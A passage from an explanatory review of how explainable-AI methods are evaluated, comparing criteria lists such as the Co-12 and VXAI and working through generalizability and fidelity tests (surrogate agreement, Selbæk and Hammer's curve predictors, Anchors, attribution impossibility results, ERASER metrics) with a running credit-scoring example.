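*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) also concludes that researchers can't infer fidelity from robustness or plausibility and have to measure it separately. The paper compares ways of training models on data that contains a shortcut like the snow that misled the wolf classifier. One method made models more robust when the shortcut changed, but it could lower the measured fidelity of their explanations. Other methods made explanations more plausible but improved fidelity less consistently.

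### Separating the model's errors from the explanation's

Murdoch and colleagues published their own three criteria in the same year, and these avoid the ambiguity in generalizability. Two of them separate the errors that generalizability can confuse. *Predictive accuracy* concerns errors in how the model represents the data, and *descriptive accuracy* concerns errors in how the interpretation method represents the model. The wolf classifier scores badly on predictive accuracy, while its explanation scores well on descriptive accuracy.

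They say that good average predictive accuracy isn't enough. If a model makes far more errors on one class of cases, or changes dramatically when retrained on slightly less data, people shouldn't trust interpretations of it. They also describe a common conflict between the two kinds of accuracy. Simple models are easy to describe correctly but may predict badly on complex data, while complicated models predict well but are harder to describe.

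Their third criterion, *relevancy*, is relevance to an audience, which their definition of interpretability also requires. In genomics, for example, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician might each want a different interpretation of the same model, though the interpretations should be consistent. Relevancy also helps determine which kind of accuracy to favor, since someone auditing a model for fairness may care more about descriptive accuracy than predictive accuracy. Unlike persuasibility, relevancy doesn't depend on whether the audience is satisfied.

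### Twelve properties

Nauta and colleagues reviewed papers on explanation published at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced a new method, 33% supported it only with anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable. About 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% tested explanations on people. Fewer than a quarter of those tests used experts in the relevant field.

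To show what researchers could be measuring, they collected twelve properties from the literature and called them the Co-12:

- **Content**: *correctness* (nothing but the truth about the model), *completeness* (the whole truth), *consistency* (identical inputs get identical explanations), *continuity* (similar inputs get similar explanations), *contrastivity* (the explanation answers "why not?" and "what if?") and *covariate complexity* (how complicated the features in the explanation are).
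- **Presentation**: *compactness* (size), *composition* (format) and *confidence* (whether the explanation includes information about certainty).
- **User**: *context* (relevance to the user's needs), *coherence* (fit with what the user already believes) and *controllability* (whether the user can influence or correct the explanation).

The list separates correctness from completeness, which fidelity usually combines. A heatmap that marks one relevant pixel may be correct but is probably incomplete, while one that marks the entire image is complete but probably wrong about how much each pixel matters. Nauta and colleagues reserve the word "fidelity" for agreement between the outputs of the explanation and the model, and they count this as evidence of completeness, not correctness. To show why matching outputs isn't enough to establish correctness, they cite a proof that, for any classifier,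 someone could construct another that gives the same outputs on all the data but has arbitrarily manipulated heatmaps.

Among the papers that introduced a method and measured something, 73 measured only one of the twelve properties, often coherence. Measuring only coherence is worrying because it doesn't show whether the explanation is true of the model. Researchers still use the list, though they don't necessarily test every property on it. *EXCODER* (2026), for example, draws on it to evaluate explanations of time-series classifiers, testing properties such as correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence.

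### Counting the metrics

Dembinsky and colleagues published a larger review, called VXAI (for evaluation of explainable AI), in January 2026. They searched three databases, mainly to find surveys, and then traced references back to the papers that proposed metrics. They reviewed 1,459 papers, screened 866 of them in full, and kept 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one. These papers contained over 400 metrics, many of them near-duplicates, and the reviewers merged them into 41 groups.

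They then sorted the groups by seven desiderata, or things an explanation should achieve:

- **Fidelity**: it reflects the model's true reasoning.
- **Plausibility**: it fits human expectations.
- **Parsimony**: it is short.
- **Continuity**: similar cases get similar explanations.
- **Consistency**: repeating the procedure on the same case gives the same explanation.
- **Coverage**: every case gets an explanation.
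- **Efficiency**: it is quick to compute, and the method works with many kinds of models.

Of the 41 groups, 18 aim directly at fidelity and 12 at plausibility, while only two measure coverage, two measure consistency and one measures efficiency. These counts show where researchers have put their effort, but not which properties they can measure well, because one strong metric may capture a property better than several weak proxies, as the reviewers point out. The review excludes evaluations that involve people, so it understates the work on persuasibility. The median group draws on only five papers. Published work had applied just two groups to explanations in natural language, although the reviewers think many others could be adapted.

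An explanation can do well on most of the seven desiderata and still be worthless. Suppose a lender tells every refused applicant "it was your credit history". This explanation is short, plausible, perfectly stable and available to everyone, and it takes no computation, but it has nothing to do with how the model decided. Dembinsky and colleagues make the same point with an explanation that names the same concept whatever the input. They therefore make fidelity the foundation of evaluation, whereas Yang and colleagues chose generalizability. Dembinsky and colleagues rank consistency and continuity next, then parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus, but they add that the exact order depends on the application.

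Dembinsky and colleagues disagree with Nauta and colleagues about what consistency requires. Suppose a lender replaces the forest with a different model that makes exactly the same decisions. For Nauta and colleagues, consistency includes giving both models the same explanation, at least when the explanation method uses only inputs and outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this as a general requirement because two models can reach the same decisions in different ways. They seem right if the aim is to find out how a model reaches its decisions. But a method that uses only inputs and outputs can't distinguish the two models, so any difference between its explanations would be accidental.

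### What survived from the 2019 list

The table matches the entries in the four lists only approximately, since no two lists divide up the subject in the same way.

| What it concerns | Yang and colleagues | Murdoch and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding on new cases | Generalizability | Predictive accuracy (of the model) | Continuity, in part | Left out |
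| Truth to the model | Fidelity | Descriptive accuracy | Correctness, completeness | Fidelity |
| Value to people | Persuasibility | Relevancy | Coherence, context, contrastivity, composition, controllability | Plausibility |
| Brevity and simplicity | – | – | Compactness, covariate complexity | Parsimony |
| Stability | Robustness (set apart) | A prerequisite for trusting interpretations | Continuity, consistency | Continuity, consistency |
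| Availability | Capability (set apart) | – | Completeness, in part | Coverage |
| Uncertainty | Certainty (set apart) | – | Confidence | Left out |
| Cost | – | – | Left out | Efficiency |

Every list includes fidelity, though the name varies. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* adds that the criterion only makes sense once someone has stated what the explanation should be faithful to. An explanation of another model's decision should be faithful to that model's decision logic, while an explanation that a system writes from documents should be faithful to those documents.

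Later researchers split persuasibility into plausibility, which they can score without recruiting anyone to use the explanation, and several smaller properties. Surveys of explanation for language models often focus on plausibility and fidelity, as do *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). The last of these gives "persuasiveness" as another name for plausibility.

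Generalizability mostly disappeared as a separate criterion. Dembinsky and colleagues leave out accuracy against the true outcomes because they are evaluating explanations of black-box models, not readable models trained to make predictions. They would bring it back only when the model is its own explanation, since fidelity then has nothing to measure. Leaving it out is reasonable if the purpose of an explanation is to describe a model. It is less helpful to the loan officer who wants to learn about borrowers, because that requires knowing whether the patterns in the explanation hold for new ones.

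The main additions are brevity, stability and cost. Yang and colleagues had already discussed stability, as robustness, but later researchers treat it as something any explanation should have. Capability also reappears in later work, as coverage. The Co-12 includes certainty as confidence, but Dembinsky and colleagues dropped it, arguing that a confidence score gives the user extra information but doesn't measure how good the explanation is.

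Yang and colleagues acknowledged three gaps, and later researchers filled only one of them, completeness. Nauta and colleagues made it a separate property, while Dembinsky and colleagues made it part of fidelity. Neither list includes causality as a criterion, although 13 of the 41 groups of metrics involve changing the model or its input and observing the effect. Novelty in Yang and colleagues' sense is also missing from both lists, and the emphasis on plausibility probably makes that gap worse. A heatmap that picked out a real sign of disease that doctors didn't yet recognize would score lower because it didn't match their expectations.

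## How is generalizability measured?

The simplest way to measure generalizability is to treat the explanation as a model and score its predictions on held-out data. For a surrogate tree, this means cases that nobody used to build the tree or the model it explains. Yang and colleagues found that researchers had mostly done this for models that people can read directly. One of their examples is the decision set, a collection of if-then rules, which Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues scored by AUC. For loans, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad risk gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

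*Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (Che et al., 2015) applied the same test to surrogates of black-box models. According to the survey *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Che and colleagues trained three deep neural networks on records from a pediatric intensive care unit, then fitted gradient boosting trees to the networks' predictions. (Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.) The trees predicted deaths and ventilator-free days about as well as the networks did, or better. But the trees may not be much easier to read. Rudin lists boosted trees among the complicated models, alongside random forests and deep networks.

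### Predicting the outcome or the model

A surrogate's accuracy on the true outcomes and its agreement with the black box limit each other. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loan applicants, and a surrogate agrees with it on 90 of them. There are only two possible answers for each applicant, so the surrogate is wrong whenever it departs from a correct prediction and right whenever it departs from an incorrect one. If all 10 disagreements are about applicants the model got right, the surrogate is right about only 70. If they are all about applicants the model got wrong, it is right about 90. In general, for a model $f$ and a surrogate $g$,

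$$|\text{accuracy}(g) - \text{accuracy}(f)| \le 1 - \text{agreement}(f, g)$$

A 90% agreement rate can also mean very little. If a model refuses one applicant in ten, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it 90% of the time.

Rudin has a different objection to 90% agreement, which is that people can't trust a surrogate's explanations if a tenth of them are wrong about the model. This seems a little too strong, since a lender with both models can run them on the same applicant and see whether they disagree. But this check can't catch a surrogate that gives the same answer as the model for a different reason.

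### Turning other explanations into predictors

A partial dependence plot or a list of attributions doesn't make predictions, so Selbæk and Hammer first have to turn it into something that does.

Partial dependence is the easiest case because it already provides one curve per feature. To predict the German Credit forest's output for a new applicant, we start from the forest's average predicted risk, read each curve at the applicant's value, and add the readings. With made-up numbers, the average risk might be 0.30. The curve for loan length might be 0.12 above its own average at 48 months, the curve for balance 0.08 above its average at 100 marks, and the curve for credit history 0.05 below. The prediction is then 0.45. In symbols,

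$$g_E(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_{j} c_j(x_j)$$

where $c_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, shifted so that it averages zero over the training data. The intercept $\alpha_0$, which sets the overall level, is the only number that Selbæk and Hammer fit.

*Accumulated local effects* (ALE) also produces one curve per feature, but avoids the impossible cases that partial dependence creates. It divides the range of loan lengths into narrow intervals. For each interval, it takes only the applicants whose loans fall within it, changes their loan length from the bottom of the interval to the top, and averages the change in predicted risk. It then adds up these averages from the shortest loan to the longest to produce the curve.

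SHAP and LIME take more work because they give numbers for individual cases. Selbæk and Hammer collect a feature's attributions for many training cases and sort the cases into 20 bins by the feature's value. They then average the attributions in each bin and join the averages with straight lines. Because LIME's coefficients are slopes, Selbæk and Hammer first multiply each coefficient by the distance between the case's value and the feature's mean.

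The score $Q(E)$ is the resulting predictor's $R^2$ on held-out data, measured against either the black box's outputs or the true outcomes. A predictor that always outputs the average of those values has a score of 0, and a worse predictor has a negative score.

Feeding the curves into a flexible learner would easily raise the scores, but the improvement might come from the learner rather than the curves. Selbæk and Hammer make this objection to an earlier method by Danish Pruthi and colleagues, which measures how much a student model improves when it trains with access to explanations. A stronger student can extract more from the same explanation and also find patterns in the data that the explanation never contained.

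They also warn against the shortcut of predicting a new case by averaging the total SHAP attributions of similar training cases. SHAP's contributions always add up to the model's output minus its average output, so the shortcut just averages the model's outputs on nearby cases. It would give the same answer if someone had invented the individual attributions, as long as the totals were right.

### Why adding up curves can be optimal

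If the features are independent, the sum of a model's partial dependence curves approximates the model with the smallest average squared error of any additive predictor (a constant plus one function of each feature). Selbæk and Hammer prove this using a standard decomposition of functions, but there is a shorter proof. Let $f$ be the model, $g$ the sum of the curves plus the model's average output, and $r = f - g$ the approximation error.

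1. The partial dependence curve at 48 months is the average prediction when we give everyone a 48-month loan. If loan length is independent of the other features, people who really have 48-month loans are otherwise like everyone else, so the curve also gives the average prediction for them.
2. Among those people, $r$ therefore averages zero. The loan-length curve accounts for their whole average difference from the overall mean, and the other curves average zero for them as they do for everyone. The same argument works for any value of any feature.
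3. So $r$ is uncorrelated with every function of a single feature, and with every sum of such functions. For any other additive predictor $a$, this gives

$$E[(f-a)^2] = E[r^2] + E[(g-a)^2]$$

The last term can't be negative, so $a$ can't beat $g$.

The remaining part of $r$ consists of interactions between features, such as a long loan mattering only when the balance is low, and no additive explanation can express these interactions.

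The first step fails when features depend on each other. Suppose a model multiplies two features that are always equal in the data and take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often. The output is 1 when both are 1 or both are −1, and 0 when both are 0. To find the partial dependence curve at 1, we set the first feature to 1 and leave the second alone. This creates impossible cases such as (1, −1), and the outputs average zero. The same happens at every other value, so both curves are flat and their sum predicts ⅔ for every case. However, the square of the first feature is also an additive predictor and gives the correct output for every case.

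The theorem also provides a test for dependence between features. If the features are independent, rescaling the curves cannot improve the predictor, so an improvement suggests dependence. In simulated data with independent features, rescaling changed the score for partial dependence by at most 0.4% for three of the four kinds of model, and slightly lowered it for random forests. When the features had a correlation of 0.85, rescaling raised the score by 4% for random forests and 59% for neural networks.

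### What Selbæk and Hammer found

They used 13 real datasets, on subjects such as wine quality, diabetes and spam, and nine synthetic designs, which let them set the correlations and interactions. They trained random forests, gradient boosting models, neural networks and support vector machines on each, using 20 random splits into training and test data. They excluded German Credit because more than 60% of its columns, once encoded as numbers, take only two values, and curves through two points can't show much difference between explanation methods.

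The table gives the average $R^2$ against the black box's output on the real datasets. In the "shuffled" column, each curve's values are kept but assigned to the wrong feature values. In the "rescaled" column, each curve has a fitted coefficient.

| Method | As given | Shuffled | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
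| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Shuffling lowered every method's score from respectable to worse than always predicting the average, so the score does depend on what the explanation contains. Selbæk and Hammer also used damaged curves to test rival metrics, some of which gave better scores to the damaged curves than to the originals. LIME's score fell the least, but only because LIME shrinks its coefficients, which makes its curves so flat that they lower the score less when they are wrong. Rescaling the curves recovers most of the lost score.

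SHAP's lead over partial dependence was statistically significant, while the difference between ALE and partial dependence was not. However, partial dependence beat SHAP by a tiny margin on all five synthetic designs with independent features, as the theorem predicts. SHAP's advantage appears when features are dependent, as they almost always are in real data.

Selbæk and Hammer compared the explanation methods with a control that used no explanation. They sorted cases into bins by each feature's value, averaged the black box's predictions in each bin, and used those averages as curves. With rescaling, the control scored about 0.78. They emphasize that SHAP, ALE and partial dependence all beat it, but none by more than about 0.04, and LIME's rescaled score was lower than the control's. Plotting the model's predictions against each feature thus seems to be enough to get most of the score.

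The researchers also dropped a fourteenth dataset from the averages because the partial dependence curves for one support vector machine were so far off that they dominated every average. They admit that this removed the clearest real example of the problem their theorem describes.

### Should lenders explain a black box or avoid one?

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes, partly because accuracy usually doesn't suffer. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements. American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors, to predict re-arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was no more accurate than three rules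 about age, sex and prior offenses.

A post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the original model and make it unnecessary. This argument applies most clearly to surrogate models, since a list of three reasons couldn't replace the original anyway. A flawed explanation also leaves people with two models to troubleshoot. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would only require organizations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

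Selbæk and Hammer think their results lean toward using black boxes. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917 when predicting yes-or-no outcomes. An additive spline model, which fits a smooth curve to each feature and adds them up, had an AUC of 0.900. People can read such a model from its curves, so it is roughly what Rudin would recommend. The predictor built from SHAP scored 0.895. If a lender can get the black box's accuracy, and its explanations carry nearly as much information about borrowers as the readable model does, the lender apparently gives up very little by choosing the black box.

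A gap of 0.017 means that, out of 1,000 random pairs of one good and one bad risk, the black box would rank about 17 more pairs correctly than the readable model. That might matter to a large lender, but it's small enough to fit Rudin's claim that the difference is often insignificant. The gap is also an average from fixed datasets, and it was measured against only one kind of readable model. A spline model with a few interactions might do better, and so might a model whose builders had used it to find and fix problems in the data, as Rudin's team did in New York.

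The comparison between 0.895 and 0.900 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures measure how well outcomes are predicted, and a predictor can do that well without describing the black box. Measured against the black box's output, the SHAP predictor's $R^2$ was about 0.80, so it missed about a fifth of the variation in that output. Additive explanations also can't convey interactions, to which Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black boxes' advantage over the spline model.

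They reply that the theorem guarantees good explanations when features are independent, and that dependence lowers $R^2$ by only 1% to 2% at correlations typical of real data. But that estimate comes from the synthetic designs. On the real datasets, rescaling raised the score of partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, or about 15%. Dependence between features may not be the only cause, but the 1% to 2% estimate looks too low.

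Selbæk and Hammer don't claim to have settled the debate, which they say depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions. An applicant who disputes a refusal may care more about whether the stated reason was the real one than about a 0.017 difference in AUC. Rudin's weaker proposal seems sensible under either side's assumptions, because it would show each lender how large the gap is on its own data.

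### Can a local explanation generalize?

A local explanation covers one prediction, so it generalizes only if someone can learn something from it about other cases. In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also created LIME, made this explicit by explaining a prediction with a rule that includes its own conditions. For applicant 18, such a rule might be "if the loan is longer than 36 months and the balance is under 200 marks, the forest refuses". Two numbers describe how well a rule $A$ generalizes from the original case $x$ to other cases $z$:

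$$\text{precision}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\big), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P(z \text{ satisfies } A)$$

If 80 out of 1,000 applicants meet the rule's conditions and the forest refuses 76 of them, the rule has a coverage of 8% and a precision of 95%. Precision measures agreement with the forest's decisions, so a rule can have perfect precision even if the forest is wrong about every applicant the rule covers. Higher precision also tends to mean lower coverage. For example, a rule that lists every detail of applicant 18's file has perfect precision but covers almost nobody else. The method searches for rules with high precision, typically 95%, and then selects for wider coverage. It estimates precision on altered copies of the original case, so the figure is worth checking on real held-out applicants.

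A feature attribution has no such conditions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using one to infer how changing a feature would affect the prediction can be no better than guessing. For example, if SHAP gives loan length a contribution of +0.20 to the predicted risk, a shorter loan would not necessarily lower that risk.

Even with only one feature, SHAP can give the same attribution for two models that respond to a change in that feature in opposite ways. Suppose two lenders' models use only loan length. Both give an applicant with a 48-month loan a risk of 0.50, and both give an average risk of 0.30 across all applicants. SHAP's contributions must add up to the difference between these two values, so loan length gets +0.20 in both models. But between 42 and 54 months, risk rises with loan length in the first model and falls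 in the second. Asking for a slightly shorter loan would therefore lower the applicant's predicted risk with the first lender and raise it with the second.

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have. *Completeness* means that the contributions sum to the difference between the output and its average over some baseline cases. *Linearity* means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. Now imagine someone who has to decide from an attribution whether a model's output is rising or falling near a case. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all the rising models, and the specificity the lowest among all the falling ones. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

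$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The proof generalizes the example of the two lenders. However a model behaves near the case, one can change its behavior far from the case to give the baseline average, and therefore the attribution, any value. This requires a flexible model, such as a neural network. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

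The theorem is about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in models that weren't built to fool SHAP. For a very simple family of random one-feature curves, they prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ordinary neural networks on standard datasets and checked the attributions against what happened when they moved one feature up and down by 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both for deciding whether to raise or lower a feature and for judging whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods, including LIME and the plain gradient (the model's slope at the case), could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

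SHAP's poor result here is compatible with its good result in Selbæk and Hammer's study. They combined attributions from many cases into curves and predicted the output for other real cases, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues used one case's attribution to predict what would happen if a single feature changed. Curves that accurately predict which applicants the forest rates as risky can still be wrong about how changing the loan's length would affect applicant 18's result. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then querying the model directly. For applicant 18, that means rerunning the application with loan lengths of 42, 36 and 30 months.

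### Do explanations of different samples match?

Some researchers test whether the explanations themselves generalize. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* starts from images on which a model behaves the same way, such as photographs it correctly labels as deer. An explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to preserve the prediction, or whose removal is enough to change it. The researchers split the images randomly in half, list the $K$ most common explanations for each half, and divide the number of explanations on both lists by the number on at least one. If each list has five explanations and four are the same, the score is 4/6, or 0.67.

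The most common explanations were usually stable across the two halves, and in most of the cases studied, ten or fewer explanations covered every image. Short explanations covered more images than long ones. Long explanations also tend to score worse on overlap, partly because two explanations that differ by a single concept count as completely different.

Overlap can't show that the explanations are true, because a method that gave the same concept as the explanation for everything would get a perfect score. The researchers partly address this by mixing in images of other behaviors, which makes each explanation cover a much smaller share of the images. Even so, some of the explanations with the widest coverage are strange, such as "fairy" and "coal" for satellite photographs of annual crops. The model may have been relying on something odd, or the method may have mislabeled the model's internal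 representation.

*The Generalizability of Explanations* (Tan, 2023) tests whether a neural network can learn to imitate an explanation method. Tan trains the network to predict the method's heatmap from an image of a handwritten digit. If the network fails on new images, the explanations are probably erratic. But a method that always highlighted the same pixel would be very easy to imitate, so Tan multiplies the score for how well the network learns the method by a second score, which is higher when the imitated heatmaps are more alike for images of the same digit than for images of different digits.

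The test works as expected on LIME, which gets more reliable as it uses more altered copies of the image. LIME scored 0.031 with 10 copies and 0.536 with 500, while random noise scored 0.019. LIME with 100 copies and a version of SHAP both scored 0.479, ahead of plain gradients at 0.241 and integrated gradients at 0.200. Plain gradients were the easiest to learn, but they scored lower because their heatmaps looked too similar for different digits.

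We can infer little about the classifier from a high score on Tan's test. A heatmap that copied the ink of each digit would be easy to learn and would differ between a 3 and a 7, but would have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

### Predicting behavior on unfamiliar input

Held-out cases usually resemble the training data, so a good score on them may not last if, for example, a lender starts taking applications from a different country. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how models would treat a kind of input absent from their training data. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. In training, every valid string had properly nested parentheses, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening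 and closing parentheses. A model could therefore classify all the training strings correctly by counting or by checking the nesting. The new strings had equal numbers in the wrong order, like ")(", which counting would accept and checking the nesting would reject.

Li and colleagues looked at the models' attention, which determines how much weight a model gives to each position in a string. In some models, part of the attention mechanism separated positions by whether the string up to that point had more closing than opening parentheses. Using only familiar strings, they predicted that models with this pattern would follow the nesting rule on the new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with the pattern did. About a third of the models that followed the rule lacked the pattern.

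The training settings alone, such as the number of layers, predicted the rule even better than the attention pattern did (an AUC of 0.95 against 0.85). For models trained with an unfamiliar combination of settings, however, the AUC fell to 0.54 using the settings, about as good as guessing, but only to 0.73 using the attention pattern.

Li and colleagues then made the attention uniform across positions. If the models relied on the pattern to check nesting, this should have made them worse at it, but models with one common form of the pattern got better. In a second experiment, on turning English statements into questions, a similar pattern predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow, yet removing the pattern had almost no effect. An explanation based on these patterns would therefore generalize well but could be wrong about how the model works.

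So far this result has been shown only for small models and artificial tasks. Li and colleagues could check which patterns went with which rules because they had trained hundreds of models on the same problem, but a lender with a single forest has no comparable set of models.

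## How is fidelity measured?

An explanation can correctly predict what a model does with new cases and still be wrong about how the model works, so fidelity needs its own tests. Yang and colleagues described two. For a surrogate model, the evaluator compares its predictions with the original model's. For an explanation of a single prediction, the evaluator changes the parts of the input that the explanation highlights and measures how much the output changes. Both tests require only the model's outputs. Researchers also test fidelity by altering the model itself, or by using models whose workings they already know.

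A made-up credit model is small enough to try these tests by hand. It has three yes-or-no features: $a$ is 1 if the applicant has missed a card payment, $b$ is 1 if the applicant has missed a loan payment, and $c$ is 1 if the applicant's balance is low. The predicted risk is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.6\,(a \text{ OR } b) + 0.2\,c$$

A missed payment of either kind adds 0.6, and missing both kinds still adds only 0.6. Our applicant has all three problems, so $f = 0.9$. We remove a feature by setting it to 0.

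The Shapley values for this applicant are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Whichever of $a$ and $b$ we reveal first gets the whole 0.6, so each gets 0.3 on average. A cruder method, *occlusion*, removes one feature at a time and records the drop in the score. It gives 0, 0 and 0.2, because removing one missed payment doesn't lower the score while the other remains. Neither method is wrong, but the tests below differ on which explanation is more faithful.

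### Comparing a surrogate with the model

For yes-or-no decisions, the fidelity of a surrogate $g$ is the share of cases on which it agrees with the model:

$$\text{agreement}(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,g(x_i) = f(x_i)\,]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For scores, evaluators use the squared error or $R^2$ instead. Agreement is still a standard measure, and Stefanowski (2026) lists it first among automatic measures in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*.

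Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 0.5, and the surrogate $g = 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.2c$ ignores missed loan payments. The surrogate agrees with the model on six of the eight kinds of applicant, which is three quarters of applicants if all kinds are equally common. But if everyone who has missed a loan payment has also missed a card payment, the two agree on every applicant, even though the model uses missed loan payments.

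*Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020) calls agreement between outputs *external* fidelity, and distinguishes it from *internal* fidelity, which is how well the surrogate mimics the way the model decides. One way to test internal fidelity is to run the same explanation method on the model and the surrogate and compare the results. For our applicant, the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 for the model but 0.6, 0 and 0.2 for the surrogate, which shows that the two decide differently. However, this test requires us to trust the explanation method, which is often what we wanted to test.

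Measuring agreement takes one query to the model per test case and uses only the model's decisions. It works for any explanation that makes predictions, such as a surrogate tree or a set of rules. A feature attribution doesn't make predictions, so an evaluator would first have to turn it into something that does, as Selbæk and Hammer did.

A local surrogate only has to match the model near one case. LIME's loss therefore weights each squared error by how close the altered copy is to that case:

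$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the original case $x$ and the altered copy $z$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Let $D$ be the number of features changed, and choose $\sigma$ so that the weight is 1 for the applicant, 1/2 after one change, 1/16 after two and 1/512 after three. We can then compare the surrogate above with an even simpler one that ignores missed payments altogether:

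| Surrogate | Loss, all eight cases weighted equally | Loss with LIME's weights |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 + 0.6a + 0.2c$ | 0.72 | 0.203 |
| $0.7 + 0.2c$ | 0.72 | 0.023 |

The two surrogates tie when everyone is weighted equally. With LIME's weights, the surrogate that ignores missed payments scores far better, because it is wrong only about people with no missed payments, who differ from our applicant in at least two ways and so get little weight. It correctly predicts that fixing one missed payment wouldn't help this applicant, but it badly misrepresents the model as a whole. A low local loss therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the kernel width $\sigma$.

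Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users this loss with each explanation, so they can see when no linear explanation fits. This adds almost no computation, because LIME has already queried the model on the altered copies. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest using 5,000 copies, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network.

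### Removing the features an explanation names

Most tests of feature attributions are *perturbation tests*, which change the features an explanation names and watch the output. Two of the most widely used come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Let $R$ be the set of features that an explanation names, and let $f$ be the probability the model gives to its original prediction. Then

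$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R)$$

where $x \setminus R$ is the input without the named features and $f(R)$ is the output when only those features remain. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means the prediction depended on what the explanation named. *Low* sufficiency is good, because it means that the named features were nearly enough by themselves. The name is confusing, and "sufficiency loss" would be clearer.

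| Features named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency loss |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 0.2 |
| $c$ | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 0.2 | 0 |
| all three | 0.8 | 0 |

If an explanation can name only one feature, $c$ is the better choice by comprehensiveness, because the applicant's score depends on $c$ and, given $b$, doesn't depend on $a$. But $a$ is the better choice by sufficiency, because $a$ alone would produce most of the score and $c$ alone wouldn't.

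The last row shows that an explanation can get the best possible result on both measures by naming everything. The same problem affects Yang and colleagues' rule that a larger change in the output means a more faithful explanation. Evaluators therefore have to compare explanations of the same size. DeYoung and colleagues either cut each ranking of words at the average length of the passages people marked, or average the scores over cuts at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They call these averages AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve".

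They also score a random ranking, since the raw numbers depend heavily on the model. These are their results for a model that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative:

| Ranking of words | Match with people's passages | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

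LIME had the best scores on both fidelity measures, although its choice of words matched people's choices barely better than a random ranking did. An evaluator who checked only whether the highlighted words looked sensible would have picked attention. On a dataset of medical trials, where the model performed poorly, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.006 and the random ranking's was −0.001. A negative value means that the model's confidence in its prediction rose when the words ranked as most important were removed.

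With five cuts, both measures together take only eleven queries per prediction: one for the original text, five with words removed and five with only those words kept. The evaluator needs the model's probabilities but not its internals. The tests suit any explanation that picks out parts of an input. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have also applied ablation to explanations that point to training examples or model components.

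Both measures remain in regular use. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models with some attention layers removed, applies them to LIME and Kernel SHAP, a sampling version of SHAP. It uses cuts from 10% to 50% of the words. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses versions of the measures with a single cut.

Deleting a word from a text is easy, but the balance on a loan application can't be left blank. Shanklin and colleagues compare eight fidelity measures, two of which make random changes to features instead of deleting them. PGI perturbs the features that the explanation ranks highest, which should change the prediction substantially. PGU perturbs all the others, which should not change the prediction. PGI roughly corresponds to comprehensiveness, and PGU to sufficiency.

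### Removing features in order

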